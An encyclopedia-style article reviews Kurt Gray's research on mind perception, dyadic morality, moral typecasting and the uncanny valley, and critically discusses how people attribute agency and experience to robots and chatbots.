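# Kurt Gray's research on mind perception and how people attribute minds to AI

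## Kurt Gray and the two dimensions of perceived mind

Mind perception is the judgment that something can think or feel, whether or not it can. People make this judgment about each other and about pets, gods, companies and cars that fail to start. Kurt Gray, a social psychologist at Ohio State University, studies when people see a mind in something and how that perception shapes their moral views. Much of his research concerns robots, algorithms and AI systems. His experiments measure what people perceive in these machines and do not test whether any machine has a mind.

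Gray earned his doctorate at Harvard in 2010 under the psychologist Daniel Wegner, worked at the University of Maryland, and then spent many years at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In autumn 2025 he moved to Ohio State University to head a research programme on polarization and misinformation, according to the university's announcement by Lauren Pond. His Ohio State profile, *Dr. Kurt Gray*, lists morality, religion, politics and the psychology of AI among his fields. His main collaborators on research about machines have been Adam Waytz, Yochanan Bigman, Kai Chi Yam, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danica Dillion.

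Researchers who study human–AI interaction have adopted Gray's vocabulary and survey questions. Malle (2019), a critic of his model, credits it in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There* with "seminal impact" on the study of human–robot interaction. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) list later experiments that link the model's two dimensions to people's willingness to interact with a robot, to how helpful they find a chatbot, and to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. In a 2026 project, *Mind and Moral Status Attribution in Large Language Models*, Metzgar has six language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce text, answer an adapted version of the survey.

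### The 2007 study

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a one-page article in *Science* whose first author was Heather Gray, tested what psychologists had generally assumed, that things simply have more or less mind. Its online survey asked about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot head that MIT engineers built in the late 1990s. The survey described Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals by sight and sound and replies with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles".

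Each visitor to the site chose one of 24 surveys. Eighteen were about a mental capacity, such as feeling pain, and six were about a personal judgment, such as which character the visitor liked more. Each survey repeated one question for all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters. Respondents answered on a five-point scale, from "much more" for one character, through "both equally", to much more for the other. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, or about 100 per survey. Respondents had found the site through links on other psychology pages; 64% were women, 78% were white and 70% were Christian.

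For each capacity, Gray and colleagues averaged each character's ratings over its 12 comparisons and all respondents to that survey, which produced a table of mean scores for 13 characters on 18 capacities. They then computed how strongly each pair of capacities correlated across the characters. Fear and hunger, for example, correlate if the characters that rank high on one also rank high on the other. Finally, they ran a principal components analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying factors that can reproduce a large set of correlations. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for, measured in units of one capacity's variance. With 18 capacities, the eigenvalues add up to 18, and the usual rule is to keep factors with eigenvalues above 1.

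Two factors met the cutoff. The larger had an eigenvalue of 15.85 and accounted for 88% of the variance across the 18 capacities. The researchers called it experience, the perceived capacity to feel. It included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The smaller had an eigenvalue of 1.46 and accounted for 8% of the variance. They called it agency, the perceived capacity to plan, exercise self-control and act. It included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

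These percentages describe the factors before rotation, a step that turns the two axes so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them. After rotation, each factor explains about 48% of the variance, calculated by squaring and adding the loadings (the correlations between capacities and factors) that Gray and colleagues published. The unrotated percentages can therefore make Agency look less important than it is. Before rotation, however, a single general axis, from less mind to more, did account for most of the differences between characters.

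Participants rated adults high on both experience and agency, and the dead woman low on both. They rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God low on experience and high on agency. According to Ladak and colleagues, the robot Kismet was rated about the same as the dead woman on experience, and between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency. Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did, but this was one of 234 group comparisons. Of those, 23 were statistically significant, and about 12 would be expected by chance alone.

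Four of the six personal judgments (liking a character, wanting to save it, wanting to make it happy, thinking it has a soul) rose with both experience and agency. The other two were each tied mainly to one dimension. When respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death, they tended to think the one rated higher in agency deserved more punishment (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). When they imagined having to harm one of the characters, they tended to be more reluctant to harm the one rated higher in experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Gray and colleagues connected this to an old philosophical distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong and so can be held responsible, and moral patients, who can be wronged or helped and so may have rights. On their account, people look for agency when they decide who is responsible, and for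 experience when they decide who deserves protection. In *What does it mean to have a mind*, a Harvard University news article about the study, Gray said, for example, that ending the life support of a man in a persistent vegetative state feels wrong to anyone who sees him as having feelings.

These correlations are uncertain because each rests on only 13 points, one per character. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.22 across 13 cases is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.7, and a few unusual characters, such as God and the baby, can strongly influence the result. The difference between the paired correlations was statistically significant in both cases, so the contrast is more reliable than any single figure. The link between agency and deserving punishment is also partly circular. Agency includes "morality", meaning the ability to tell right from wrong and to try to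 do right, with a loading of 0.93, so it was almost bound to predict who deserves punishment.

Some capacities also load heavily on both dimensions. Consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought loads 0.68 on experience and 0.73 on agency, so differences of only 0.02 and 0.05 determine which list each belongs to. Asking the public whether a chatbot is "conscious" therefore involves both dimensions. Harvard's article called the dimensions independent, but the type of rotation used keeps factors uncorrelated whatever the data look like. In judgments of AI, at least, the two affect each other. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* that portraying an AI as sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than portraying it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience.

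### What leads people to see a mind

The 2007 survey mapped where people place different beings on the two dimensions, but it did not explain why anyone would see a mind in a robot at all. *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, a 2010 review by Waytz, Gray, Nicholas Epley and Wegner, gathered the evidence on that question and divided the causes between the thing perceived and the person perceiving it.

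Likeness to humans is the main feature that leads people to see a mind in something. A humanlike face helps, as does moving at a humanlike speed. Similarity also affects how people perceive each other's minds. In one experiment, participants credited people who shared their politics with more capacity for logical analysis than people who did not. Things that act unpredictably or cause bad outcomes also seem more intentional than things that act predictably or do good.

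Two motives make people more likely to perceive minds. One is the wish to predict and control things. People explain behavior by desires and intentions when they lack a better explanation, so a car that responds perfectly to the pedals seems mindless, but one that lurches forward when the driver brakes seems to have a mind of its own. People who had no control over a set of moving marbles attributed more intention to them. The other motive is the wish for company. Lonely people, including those whom experimenters had made to feel lonely, attributed more mental states to pets and machines and believed more strongly in God.

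Waytz and colleagues also reviewed the effects of perceiving minds. An electric shock hurts more when someone delivers it on purpose, and people cheat less when they feel that a mind is watching. In moral situations, perceiving one mind can lead people to look for another, as when people who see a victim look for a culprit. This is part of dyadic morality, Gray's theory that people judge an act immoral when they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient. The review also covers moral typecasting, a proposed tendency to see someone as either an agent or a patient, so that the more they seem like one, the less they seem like the other.

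The review predates chatbots, which resemble humans in their use of language, a cue that may be stronger than a face. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites research on infants, who treat the ability to converse as one of the most reliable signs that something is an agent. In one experiment, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk with a box covered in brown fur, and the box answered in beeps.

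What people hear about a system can also affect how much mind they attribute to it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion group then attributed more mental capacity to the models than the other groups did. The result held in a second study of 604 people nine months later. By contrast, Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether a news story used humanlike or computational metaphors and found no effect. The results may differ simply because a video that makes the case for companionship is a stronger intervention than a choice of metaphor.

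### How many dimensions?

The most thorough challenge to the two-dimensional model came from Stanford, where Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that the 2007 survey showed how people rank beings. Most readers had taken it to show which capacities people think belong together within a mind, but it may not show that. In the 2007 design, one group of people compared the characters on joy, and other people compared them on pain. If both groups put adults near the top and the robot near the bottom, joy and pain correlate, even though nobody had to consider the two together.

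Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate a being on 40 capacities. They began with beetles and robots because people disagree about them, which let the researchers see which other capacities people grant a robot when they grant it pain. Across four studies, the capacities fell into three clusters. "Body" included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. "Heart" included embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong. "Mind" included memory, sight, communication and working toward a goal. Hunger and pride, which had both fallen under experience in the 2007 study, separated almost completely. In the first of the four studies, hunger loaded 0.92 on body and almost zero on heart, while pride loaded 0.29 on body and 0.84 on heart. Robots scored well on some kinds of experience, such as seeing things and sensing temperature, and poorly on some kinds of agency, such as free will.

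Weisman and colleagues tested whether their longer list of capacities explained the different result. They put all 40 capacities into the original procedure of pairwise comparisons, with 549 new participants, and again found two dimensions close to experience and agency. A direct repeat of the 2007 study with 248 people also produced them. The researchers therefore concede that the two-dimensional result is "easily replicable" and captures something reliable about how people compare and rank different beings. They deny only that it describes how people divide up mental life itself.

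Malle objects to agency in particular. He found that it combines unlike capacities, since remembering things and reading emotions are not obviously forms of acting. In his first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities, and again three dimensions appeared. One, affect, resembled Gray's experience. The other two split Gray's agency into moral and mental regulation (having values, deliberating, choosing) and what Malle called reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering, communicating). When he asked people which capacities they would *like* a robot to have, he needed five dimensions to describe the answers.

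Other psychologists argue for a single dimension. When each participant rates 40 or more entities, from rocks and chairs to adult humans, on six to nine capacities, one component running from no mind to a highly developed mind accounts for 80 to 85% of the variance. This holds whether participants rate one entity at a time or one capacity at a time, which fits poorly with the Stanford explanation that the procedure determines the structure. But with so few capacities, separate clusters have little chance of appearing, and including rocks alongside people increases the variance along the general dimension.

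The one-dimensional result also contradicts the 2007 study less than it seems to, because 88% of the variance in that study lay along one axis before rotation. The dispute is over whether the remaining variance matters. One number is mostly enough for a rough summary of how much mind people see in things, but it cannot explain why people would punish one character and be reluctant to hurt another, which was the finding that made the two dimensions useful. Ladak and colleagues asked two questions each about agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. A model that kept all four separate fitted the answers well, while models with one or two factors fitted weakly.

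Hunger, pain and fear cluster together most consistently across the models with more than one dimension. The capacities that make up agency cluster less consistently, which complicates research on machines because agency is most of what people attribute to them.

### What people now see in chatbots

Kismet's position on the 2007 map is a poor guide to where people would place today's AI systems, because Kismet could babble and change its expression, while the systems most people meet now answer questions in full sentences. Ladak and colleagues collected the broadest recent set of ratings. They showed 975 US adults a random half of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Participants rated the entities from 0 to 100 on agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and experience (feeling pain and pleasure).

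On experience, the AI systems ranged from 4.9 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.9 for Jennie, a robotic puppy. ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's, and Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, scored slightly higher. On agency, the systems ranged from 21.9 for Jennie to 39.4 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, with ChatGPT, Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa in between. An adult human scored 94 on agency and 97 on experience.

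The old pattern of some agency and hardly any experience has persisted since language models arrived. Machines rank lower on agency than they did in 2007, but the two studies measured it differently. Kismet ranked above a chimpanzee in 2007, whereas every AI system in the new ratings ranked below an ant. The 2007 agency factor included memory, communication and recognizing emotions, on which a sociable robot might be expected to score well, while Ladak and colleagues asked only about planning and self-control. Stone's results from October 2025 also suggest that the wording matters. His 529 participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but below adults, on a factor he called thinking. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots. People seem readier to attribute thought to a chatbot than self-control, roughly as Malle's division of agency would predict.

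In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbot apologies, most participants explained their ratings of agency by describing chatbots as computation or programming, and 30% mentioned a lack of emotion.

The share of people who attribute feelings to a chatbot depends heavily on what they are asked. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 US participants about the AI systems they use every day, and 66% rated both pain and pleasure at zero. In an earlier national survey cited by Ladak and colleagues, 10% believed that ChatGPT is sentient. Yet according to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found in 2024 that a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and that frequent users attributed more. These results are compatible because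 "some degree" can mean very little, and consciousness was one of the capacities that loaded on both factors in 2007. A person may therefore call ChatGPT slightly conscious because it seems to think, while denying that it can feel pain. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also distinguish attributions of experience from attributions of intelligence.

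Nguyen and colleagues also asked their participants to act as mock jurors and divide the blame for harms involving AI. If perceived agency makes something look responsible, people who see more agency in AI should blame it more. The correlation was 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero. This test differed from the 2007 survey because it compared people rather than characters, and participants rated the AI they use themselves, not the AI in the case. The two questions measuring agency also agreed only moderately, which made the measure less reliable. Even so, the correlation was surprisingly small compared with the 0.82 that the 2007 survey found across 13 characters.

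## From perceived mind to blame and rights

The 2007 survey linked perceived agency to punishment and perceived experience to protection, but it ranked beings and did not explain how people judge an event. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people do so through dyadic morality, by comparing an act with a mental template of an immoral act. The closer the act comes to the template, the more wrong it seems.

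### The moral dyad

A template here is a typical example, not a definition. People picture a bird as small, feathered and able to fly, yet they accept that a penguin is a bird. According to dyadic morality, people think of immorality the same way. Gray and Schein (2012) report in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies* that Americans and Indians asked to name an immoral act overwhelmingly chose one with an obvious victim, such as murder.

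An act fits the template only if an observer sees an agent who acts on purpose, a patient who can suffer, and a causal link between them. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Gray restated the theory, treating harm as a matter of degree that people perceive intuitively. They added that condemnation also depends on a broken norm and on negative feeling. Dentists break no norm when they cause pain, which helps explain why people don't condemn them for it.

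Suppose a care robot drops an elderly woman while lifting her out of bed, and she breaks her wrist. The theory predicts that observers will consider the fall an accident and not blame the robot if they see it as equipment with no agency, but will condemn it if they think it heard her protest, understood it and carried on. Who or what the robot drops matters just as much. If it drops a training dummy, observers should see only a malfunction, however deliberate the movement looked, and dropping a frail, frightened woman should seem worse to them than dropping a healthy young man. The roles can also reverse. If the woman hits the robot, observers who think it feels pain should see her as the wrongdoer and the robot as her victim, while those who think it feels nothing should see only damage to the nursing home's property.

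Gray and Schein ran two small experiments to test whether agency makes an act seem more wrong when the consequences stay the same. In one, participants could save five railway workers by dropping a man onto the tracks, and 46 of 61 (75%) considered this acceptable. Other participants had to choose which of two men to drop, and only 33 of 57 (58%) found either choice acceptable, although the death toll was the same. In the other experiment, a trolley would kill five people whichever track it took, yet 41 of 66 participants considered it immoral to pick the track. Gray and Schein conclude that having a choice adds agency, which makes the act seem worse. However, the difference in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance, and singling out one of two men to die may seem wrong because it is arbitrary.

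When part of the dyad is missing, people tend to supply it, which Gray calls dyadic completion. When the agent is missing, they may sue after slipping on ice or blame God for misfortune, and people in medieval France put pigs on trial and hanged them. In the nursing home, observers who see the robot as mere equipment will therefore probably blame the nurse, the home or the manufacturer.

Completion also works in the other direction. The more immoral people find an act such as burning a flag, the more they think it has a victim. Something similar seems to happen with machines. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) describes a study in which participants who read that a scientist had deliberately abused a social robot credited the robot with more mind, and more capacity for pain, than those who read that the scientist had done the job satisfactorily.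 Kindness may have a similar effect, according to *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, a 2017 experiment in which participants judged a story about someone helping a robot.

Moral foundations theorists, led by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, deny that all moral judgment is about harm. They hold that people have separate concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their best-known evidence is that people condemn acts such as incest even when researchers tell them that nobody was hurt. Gray and Schein reply that telling participants an act is harmless does not determine whether they perceive harm, just as someone on a glass platform over the Grand Canyon knows that it is safe but still feels their heart pound. Participants also keep mentioning harm after the experimenter has ruled it out, and concerns about harm become more prominent when a distracting task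 leaves people less able to invent justifications.

This reply makes the theory harder to test. If people can perceive harm implicitly while denying it explicitly, few answers could count against the theory. Intent offers a better test, because a single template implies that intent should matter for every kind of wrong. The opposing evidence is that intent matters less for impure acts such as incest than for harmful acts such as poisoning. Sweetman and Newman, in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, describe this as arguably among the strongest evidence for separate moral systems. But another experiment found that intent had a large effect on judgments of both harmful and disgusting acts, with no difference between them. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) considers whether the original difference arose because the scenarios also varied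 in severity, weirdness and whether the act affected oneself or someone else. Gray accepts that loyalty and purity are distinct concerns, and claims only that people process them through the same template.

### Doers and sufferers

In *Moral Typecasting* (2009), Gray and Wegner proposed that people tend to see others as either doers or recipients of good and evil. They traced this tendency, which they called moral typecasting, to moral acts themselves, where the two roles normally belong to different people, such as the thief and the victim in a theft. A person known for great good or evil should therefore seem less able to suffer. They tested the idea in seven studies.

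In the second study, 38 participants imagined 14 people, including Mother Teresa, Hitler, an orphan and a radiology technician, stepping barefoot on broken glass. For each person, participants chose a face on a pain scale and rated how much blame or praise the person deserved in life. Gray and Wegner measured moral agency as the distance from the neutral midpoint of the blame–praise scale, so saints and villains could both score high. Participants attributed less pain to people with more moral agency (a correlation of −0.67 across the 14 people). The correlation was nearly the same without the villains (−0.64) and without the saints (−0.66).

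In the seventh study, 83 people divided three pills between the members of each possible pair from a group of seven. Half the participants were told that the pills caused brief pain, and the other half that they caused brief pleasure. The serial killer Ted Bundy received the most pain pills, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then a teacher and a technician. An orphan and a rape victim received the fewest. One participant reasoned that someone who had achieved as much as the Dalai Lama could cope with the pain. However, the instructions reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which encouraged them to think about sensitivity rather than what each person deserved.

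Typecasting seems to conflict with the 2007 survey, in which experience and agency were uncorrelated and adults scored high on both. Gray and Wegner responded by rotating the two axes 45 degrees. One new axis is the sum of experience and agency, or how much mind something has. The other is the difference between them, or whether it is more of a feeler or a doer, and typecasting concerns this difference. But any two uncorrelated axes can be rotated this way, so the rotation shows that the 2007 data are compatible with typecasting but provides no evidence that typecasting occurs.

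The theory implies a prediction about machines that Gray and Wegner did not test. People see machines mainly as doers, so a robot that injures someone should attract blame but little protection, and one that someone has beaten should attract sympathy but little blame. In one of the seven studies, a man called Jeffrey persuaded his friend either to leave a restaurant without paying or to book particular flights. Participants thought he acted equally intentionally in both stories, but thought he was less sensitive to pain than his friend only in the dishonest one. By the same reasoning, a program should not lose sympathy just for playing chess brilliantly, but it might for denying a sick person treatment. That loss would be hard to detect because people already rate AI systems close to zero on experience.

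Typecasting's prediction that wrongdoing makes someone seem more agentic has not held up well. In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) had 60 US adults read about a man who mugs people, works in retail, or gives food and shelter to the needy. Participants rated him on seven mental capacities taken from the 2007 survey. On a seven-point scale, the mugger averaged 3.35 for agency, the retail worker 5.06 and the volunteer 5.95. People who read that a fictional company's cigarettes caused relatively little lung cancer also rated the company as more agentic than those who read that they caused more. In *Observing Social Exclusion Leads to Dehumanizing the Victim* (2015), observers saw the person who excluded someone as less agentic than the person left out, which is also the opposite of what typecasting predicts.

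Khamitov and colleagues argue that Gray and Wegner measured only intention, blame and praise, not the wider ability to reason and plan. If so, the two sets of results are partly compatible, because people can blame a mugger for a deliberate robbery and still think he has poor self-control. Participants also thought the mugger deserved less protection from harm than the retail worker (4.02 versus 5.89), as typecasting predicts. But they thought the volunteer deserved at least as much protection as the retail worker, which is hard to reconcile with people giving Mother Teresa pills that cause pain. These results suggest that a robot that injures people may come to seem defective rather than more capable of thought, and that a helpful robot need not lose protection by being helpful.

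The philosopher Adam Arico (2012) raised a different objection in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*. Arico argued that defining morality in terms of agents and patients is too narrow, and that the experiments do not show that seeing someone as an agent causes people to stop seeing them as a patient. Arico suggested that the results may come from other differences between the characters. For example, a child is smaller than an adult as well as less responsible.

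The main replication does not resolve this objection. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein and colleagues repeated the simplest typecasting study, in which an adult or a small child knocks over a tray of glasses and injures the other. The 8,002 participants rated the adult as more responsible (5.41 against 3.77 on a seven-point scale) and as feeling less pain when injured (4.66 against 5.44). The effect on responsibility was slightly larger than in the original study. The finding is therefore reliable, but people could give these answers simply because they know what children are like.

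In *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Xiao planned a more demanding test at the University of Hong Kong, with three studies and an extension. Xiao explains in a poster that the original samples were too small, that each judgment relied on a single question, and that nobody had fully checked whether typecasting works equally for good and evil. Data collection was to start only after a journal had provisionally accepted the plan. In November 2026, the *Moral typecasting* entry in the replication atlas run by FORRT, an open-science organization, still listed only the Many Labs study and no outcome for Xiao's test. Apart from comparisons of adults and children, the evidence for typecasting therefore still comes mostly from the original experiments.

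### Blaming a machine

Gray applied this research to machines in *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), written with Yochanan Bigman, Adam Waytz and the roboticist Ron Alterovitz. They argued that people will hold robots more responsible as robots become more autonomous, and that this will depend on five perceptions. Three concern the robot's mind: whether it seems to be aware of the situation, act intentionally and have free will. The other two are how human the robot looks and how much harm it can do.

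In the nursing home, observers would ask whether the robot detected that the woman was slipping, whether it meant to let go, and whether it could have done anything else. They would more easily answer yes if the robot had a face and a voice. These questions are more specific than a general rating of agency, which may be one reason Nguyen and colleagues found such a weak link between perceived agency and blame. Still, according to Pauketat, people attribute awareness, intention and blame to AI systems that commit moral violations, even though they are generally uncomfortable with machines making moral decisions.

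Dyadic completion suggests that blaming a robot could let its makers escape blame. If people search for an agent until they find one, they may stop at a robot that looks like an agent and never consider the company. Companies would then have a reason to present their products as autonomous. People also feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. But the theory does not imply that the amount of blame is fixed, so observers could easily condemn both a robot and the firm that sold it. Gray and colleagues describe corporations as high in agency and low in experience, which makes them natural targets for blame.

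The typecasting experiments cannot show whether blaming a robot reduces blame for its operator or manufacturer. Several used a scale running from "Definitely Michael" to "Definitely Jeffrey", so blaming one man more automatically meant blaming the other less. In another, participants still held a man responsible when he killed and stole on a mafia boss's orders, but nobody asked them about the boss. A useful test would let people rate the robot, the operator and the manufacturer separately. It would still measure only blame. Whether a manufacturer should pay for an injury depends on what it did and on the law, however intentional its robot seemed.

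### Protecting a machine

*The Mind Club* (2016), which Gray completed after Wegner's death, divides minds into "thinking doers" and "vulnerable feelers". Robots usually seem like doers, so on this account greater intelligence will not by itself persuade people that they deserve protection. People would have to see them as able to feel. One study that Pauketat reviews fits this account. People attributed more emotional capacity to social robots than to robots with an economic purpose, and were more willing to protect the social robots from painful electric shocks. Bigman, Gray and their co-authors also discussed robot rights in 2019, separately from robot responsibility.

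These findings concern the protection people are willing to give a machine, which may differ from what it deserves. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), a study of how people see social robots, distinguishes between whether a robot is a moral patient, whether it ought to be treated as one, and whether people perceive it as one. Gray's research addresses only the last question. Gray and Schein go further and call questions about whether machines can think or animals can feel pain "ultimately unanswerable", because no one has direct access to another mind. That philosophical position is contestable, because evidence from behavior and from how a system works can still make some guesses better than others.

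Studies that Gray cites show why perception is an unreliable guide to what others deserve. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had eaten beef jerky attributed less mind to cows than people who had eaten cashews did. They also cite a study of prison staff in which executioners dehumanized inmates more than guards and support staff did. If rights depended on perceived experience, people could remove a victim's rights by refusing to see the victim's pain. The same motive could affect judgments of machines, since anyone who profits from an AI system's work has a reason to believe that it feels nothing. People could also make the opposite error, because a company can give a sad voice to a product that feels nothing.

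Perceived experience and agency also influence what people do. In 2024 Mayada Oudah and colleagues, including Gray, published an experiment in which people played games for money with bots. The researchers varied how human the bots looked, or how they described the bots' capacity for feeling and self-control. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give the other, so the amount measures altruism. In the trust game, a player hands over money in the hope that the other will return a share. Perceived experience affected how much people gave away, and perceived agency affected how much they entrusted to the bot. This supports treating the two dimensions separately, with evidence from decisions about money as well as ratings. The experiment does not show typecasting, in which seeing more of one dimension reduces how much people see of the other.

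### Whose idea of harm?

AI developers try to align their systems with human values, and avoiding harm is an obvious value to start from. If Gray is right, nearly everyone shares it. But in his book *Outraged* (2025), he argues that political opponents who share this concern still disagree about who is most vulnerable to harm. Gray and Schein write that people who see a highly developed mind in a fetus also give it important moral rights, while others see much less mind there. They also write that supporters of capital punishment believe it prevents murders, while opponents see no such effect and point to innocent people who were convicted.

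Gray and Schein were writing about people, so applying their theory to AI is an inference. A language model instructed to avoid harm cannot apply that instruction to abortion or the death penalty without assumptions about who can be harmed and how badly. Developers could choose those assumptions themselves, leave them to each user, or take an average of public opinion. An average would favor the majority's perceptions, even about groups whose suffering the majority tends to overlook. A system trained on human judgments might also learn the biases that Gray studies, such as typecasting, which Xiao suggests could lead people to ignore burnout among doctors because they see doctors as doing good and not as needing help.

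People can also disagree about whether AI systems themselves can be harmed. Someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer may see deleting it as harm, while someone who sees only a program will not think there is anyone to protect, even if both agree that causing needless suffering is wrong. Research on mind perception can explain their disagreement, but deciding whose judgment a system should follow takes an ethical or political argument.

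## Reactions to humanlike robots, in experiments and at work

People who see feelings in a machine may want to protect it, but they may also find it creepy. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until they look almost human and liking drops sharply. He called this drop the uncanny valley. Other researchers have since attributed it to odd facial features, to reminders of death, or to confusion about whether the robot is a person or a machine. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, attributed it to the mind that people perceive in the robot.

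On their account, a humanlike face suggests that a robot can feel. People expect machines not to feel, and the clash unsettles them. Appearance matters only because of what it suggests, so a machine with no face should be just as unsettling if people believe it has feelings. A person who lacks feelings should be unsettling too.

### The 2012 experiments

To test the effect of a face, experimenters recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its face, while others saw it only from behind, with its wiring exposed. They rated how "uneasy," "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Unease averaged 1.77 among those who saw the face and 1.32 among those who did not. Seeing the face also raised ratings of Kaspar's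 ability to feel pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but not of its ability to plan or control itself (1.87 against 2.00).

All of these averages are near the bottom of the scale, so Kaspar disturbed participants only slightly on average. Two views of one robot can't show an uncanny valley, which would require a third, more human figure that people liked more. Participants also rated how much the robot could feel and their own unease together, so a strange-looking face could have raised both ratings without one causing the other.

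In the next experiment, forty-five people read about a "Delta-Cray supercomputer" instead of seeing a face. Their unease averaged 1.22 when the text described it as an ordinary computer, only more powerful, 1.36 when it was described as able to plan ahead and control itself, and 3.27 when it was described as able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions." This is the best evidence in the paper, because the experimenters varied the computer's feelings directly and there was no appearance for people to react to.

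Still, a hungry computer is a much odder idea than one that plans, and some participants may have reacted to the oddness. Hunger and fear also suggest a machine with needs of its own, which could seem threatening, and nobody tested a computer that felt only contentment.

Gray and Wegner's supplementary survey also complicates their explanation. They asked 28 people how well words for agency and for experience described typical computers and typical humans. Participants rated computers below humans by about as much on agency as on experience, so they did not single out feeling as what machines lack. Gray and Wegner suggest that the expectation that machines lack feelings lies deeper than people's stated beliefs, and that people have grown used to machines that act by themselves.

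In the last experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man with a text about him. Unease averaged 1.88 when the text called him normal, 1.98 when it said he could not plan or make goals, and 2.88 when it said he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. This fits the prediction, although a man who feels no fear or pain may also seem dangerous. Gray and Wegner compare such people to psychopaths.

The paper overstates the size of this effect. It gives η², the share of the variation in unease that the descriptions account for, as 0.49. But η² follows from the F value and its degrees of freedom, which the paper reports as F(2, 41) = 6.50:

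η² = (2 × 6.50) / (2 × 6.50 + 41) = 0.24

The square root of 0.24 is 0.49, so Gray and Wegner probably printed η instead of η². The difference between the men remains statistically significant, but the effect is half as large as reported. Both this result and the one for the supercomputer come from about 15 people per description.

### The face or the mind?

The supercomputer raised unease by about two points, even though participants had nothing to look at, while Kaspar's face raised it by less than half a point. People may dislike the idea of a feeling machine and an almost-human face for different reasons. Some researchers now call the reaction to feeling machines the "uncanny valley of mind." Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, studied it in two preregistered experiments with 391 and 617 people, who read about either a robot that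 could think and feel or one that was a simple tool. The difference in eeriness between the two robots was larger among people who already disliked robots and smaller among those who enjoy technology.

There is good evidence that perception alone can make faces unsettling. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, had 136 participants rate ten classes of stimuli for eeriness and coldness, and compared the ratings with the predictions of nine classes of theory. The results supported configural processing, the way people perceive how the parts of a face or object fit together. If a house can look eerie, it is very unlikely to be because the house seems to have feelings. Gray and Wegner accept that the uncanny valley has several causes, and point out that even monkeys show it.

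In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception* (2020), Wang, Cheong and colleagues agree that perceived minds matter, but propose that people see a mind in an android's face at first glance and then withdraw it, and that the withdrawal feels eerie. They argue that Gray's account implies the opposite, that people attribute a mind gradually as they look. They showed 58 students the faces of humans, androids and mechanical-looking robots for 100, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, and asked how alive each face looked on a six-point scale. Ratings for androids fell from 3.14 at the shortest exposure to 2.44 and then 2.37, while those for human faces stayed near 5 and those for mechanical ones near 1.

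In a follow-up with 44 students, the researchers filtered out either the fine or the coarse detail of the android faces after the first 100 milliseconds. The drop in aliveness disappeared, and the faces also seemed somewhat less uncanny (3.99 instead of 4.39 with only fine detail left, and 3.83 instead of 4.07 with only coarse detail).

The order of the trials weakens this evidence. Every student saw all the faces at 100 milliseconds first, then at 500, then at 1,000, so longer exposure always came with greater familiarity. The follow-up suggests that familiarity matters. Its students rated the androids in an unfiltered round and a filtered round. The 100-millisecond views were the same in both, but one group rated them 3.46 in the unfiltered round and 2.69 in the filtered one. If the filtered round came second, as the description of the procedure implies, having seen the faces before lowered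 the ratings by as much as an extra 900 milliseconds did in the main study. The ratings also measured how alive the faces looked, which is not quite the same as whether they seemed able to feel.

### Telling people that robots cannot feel

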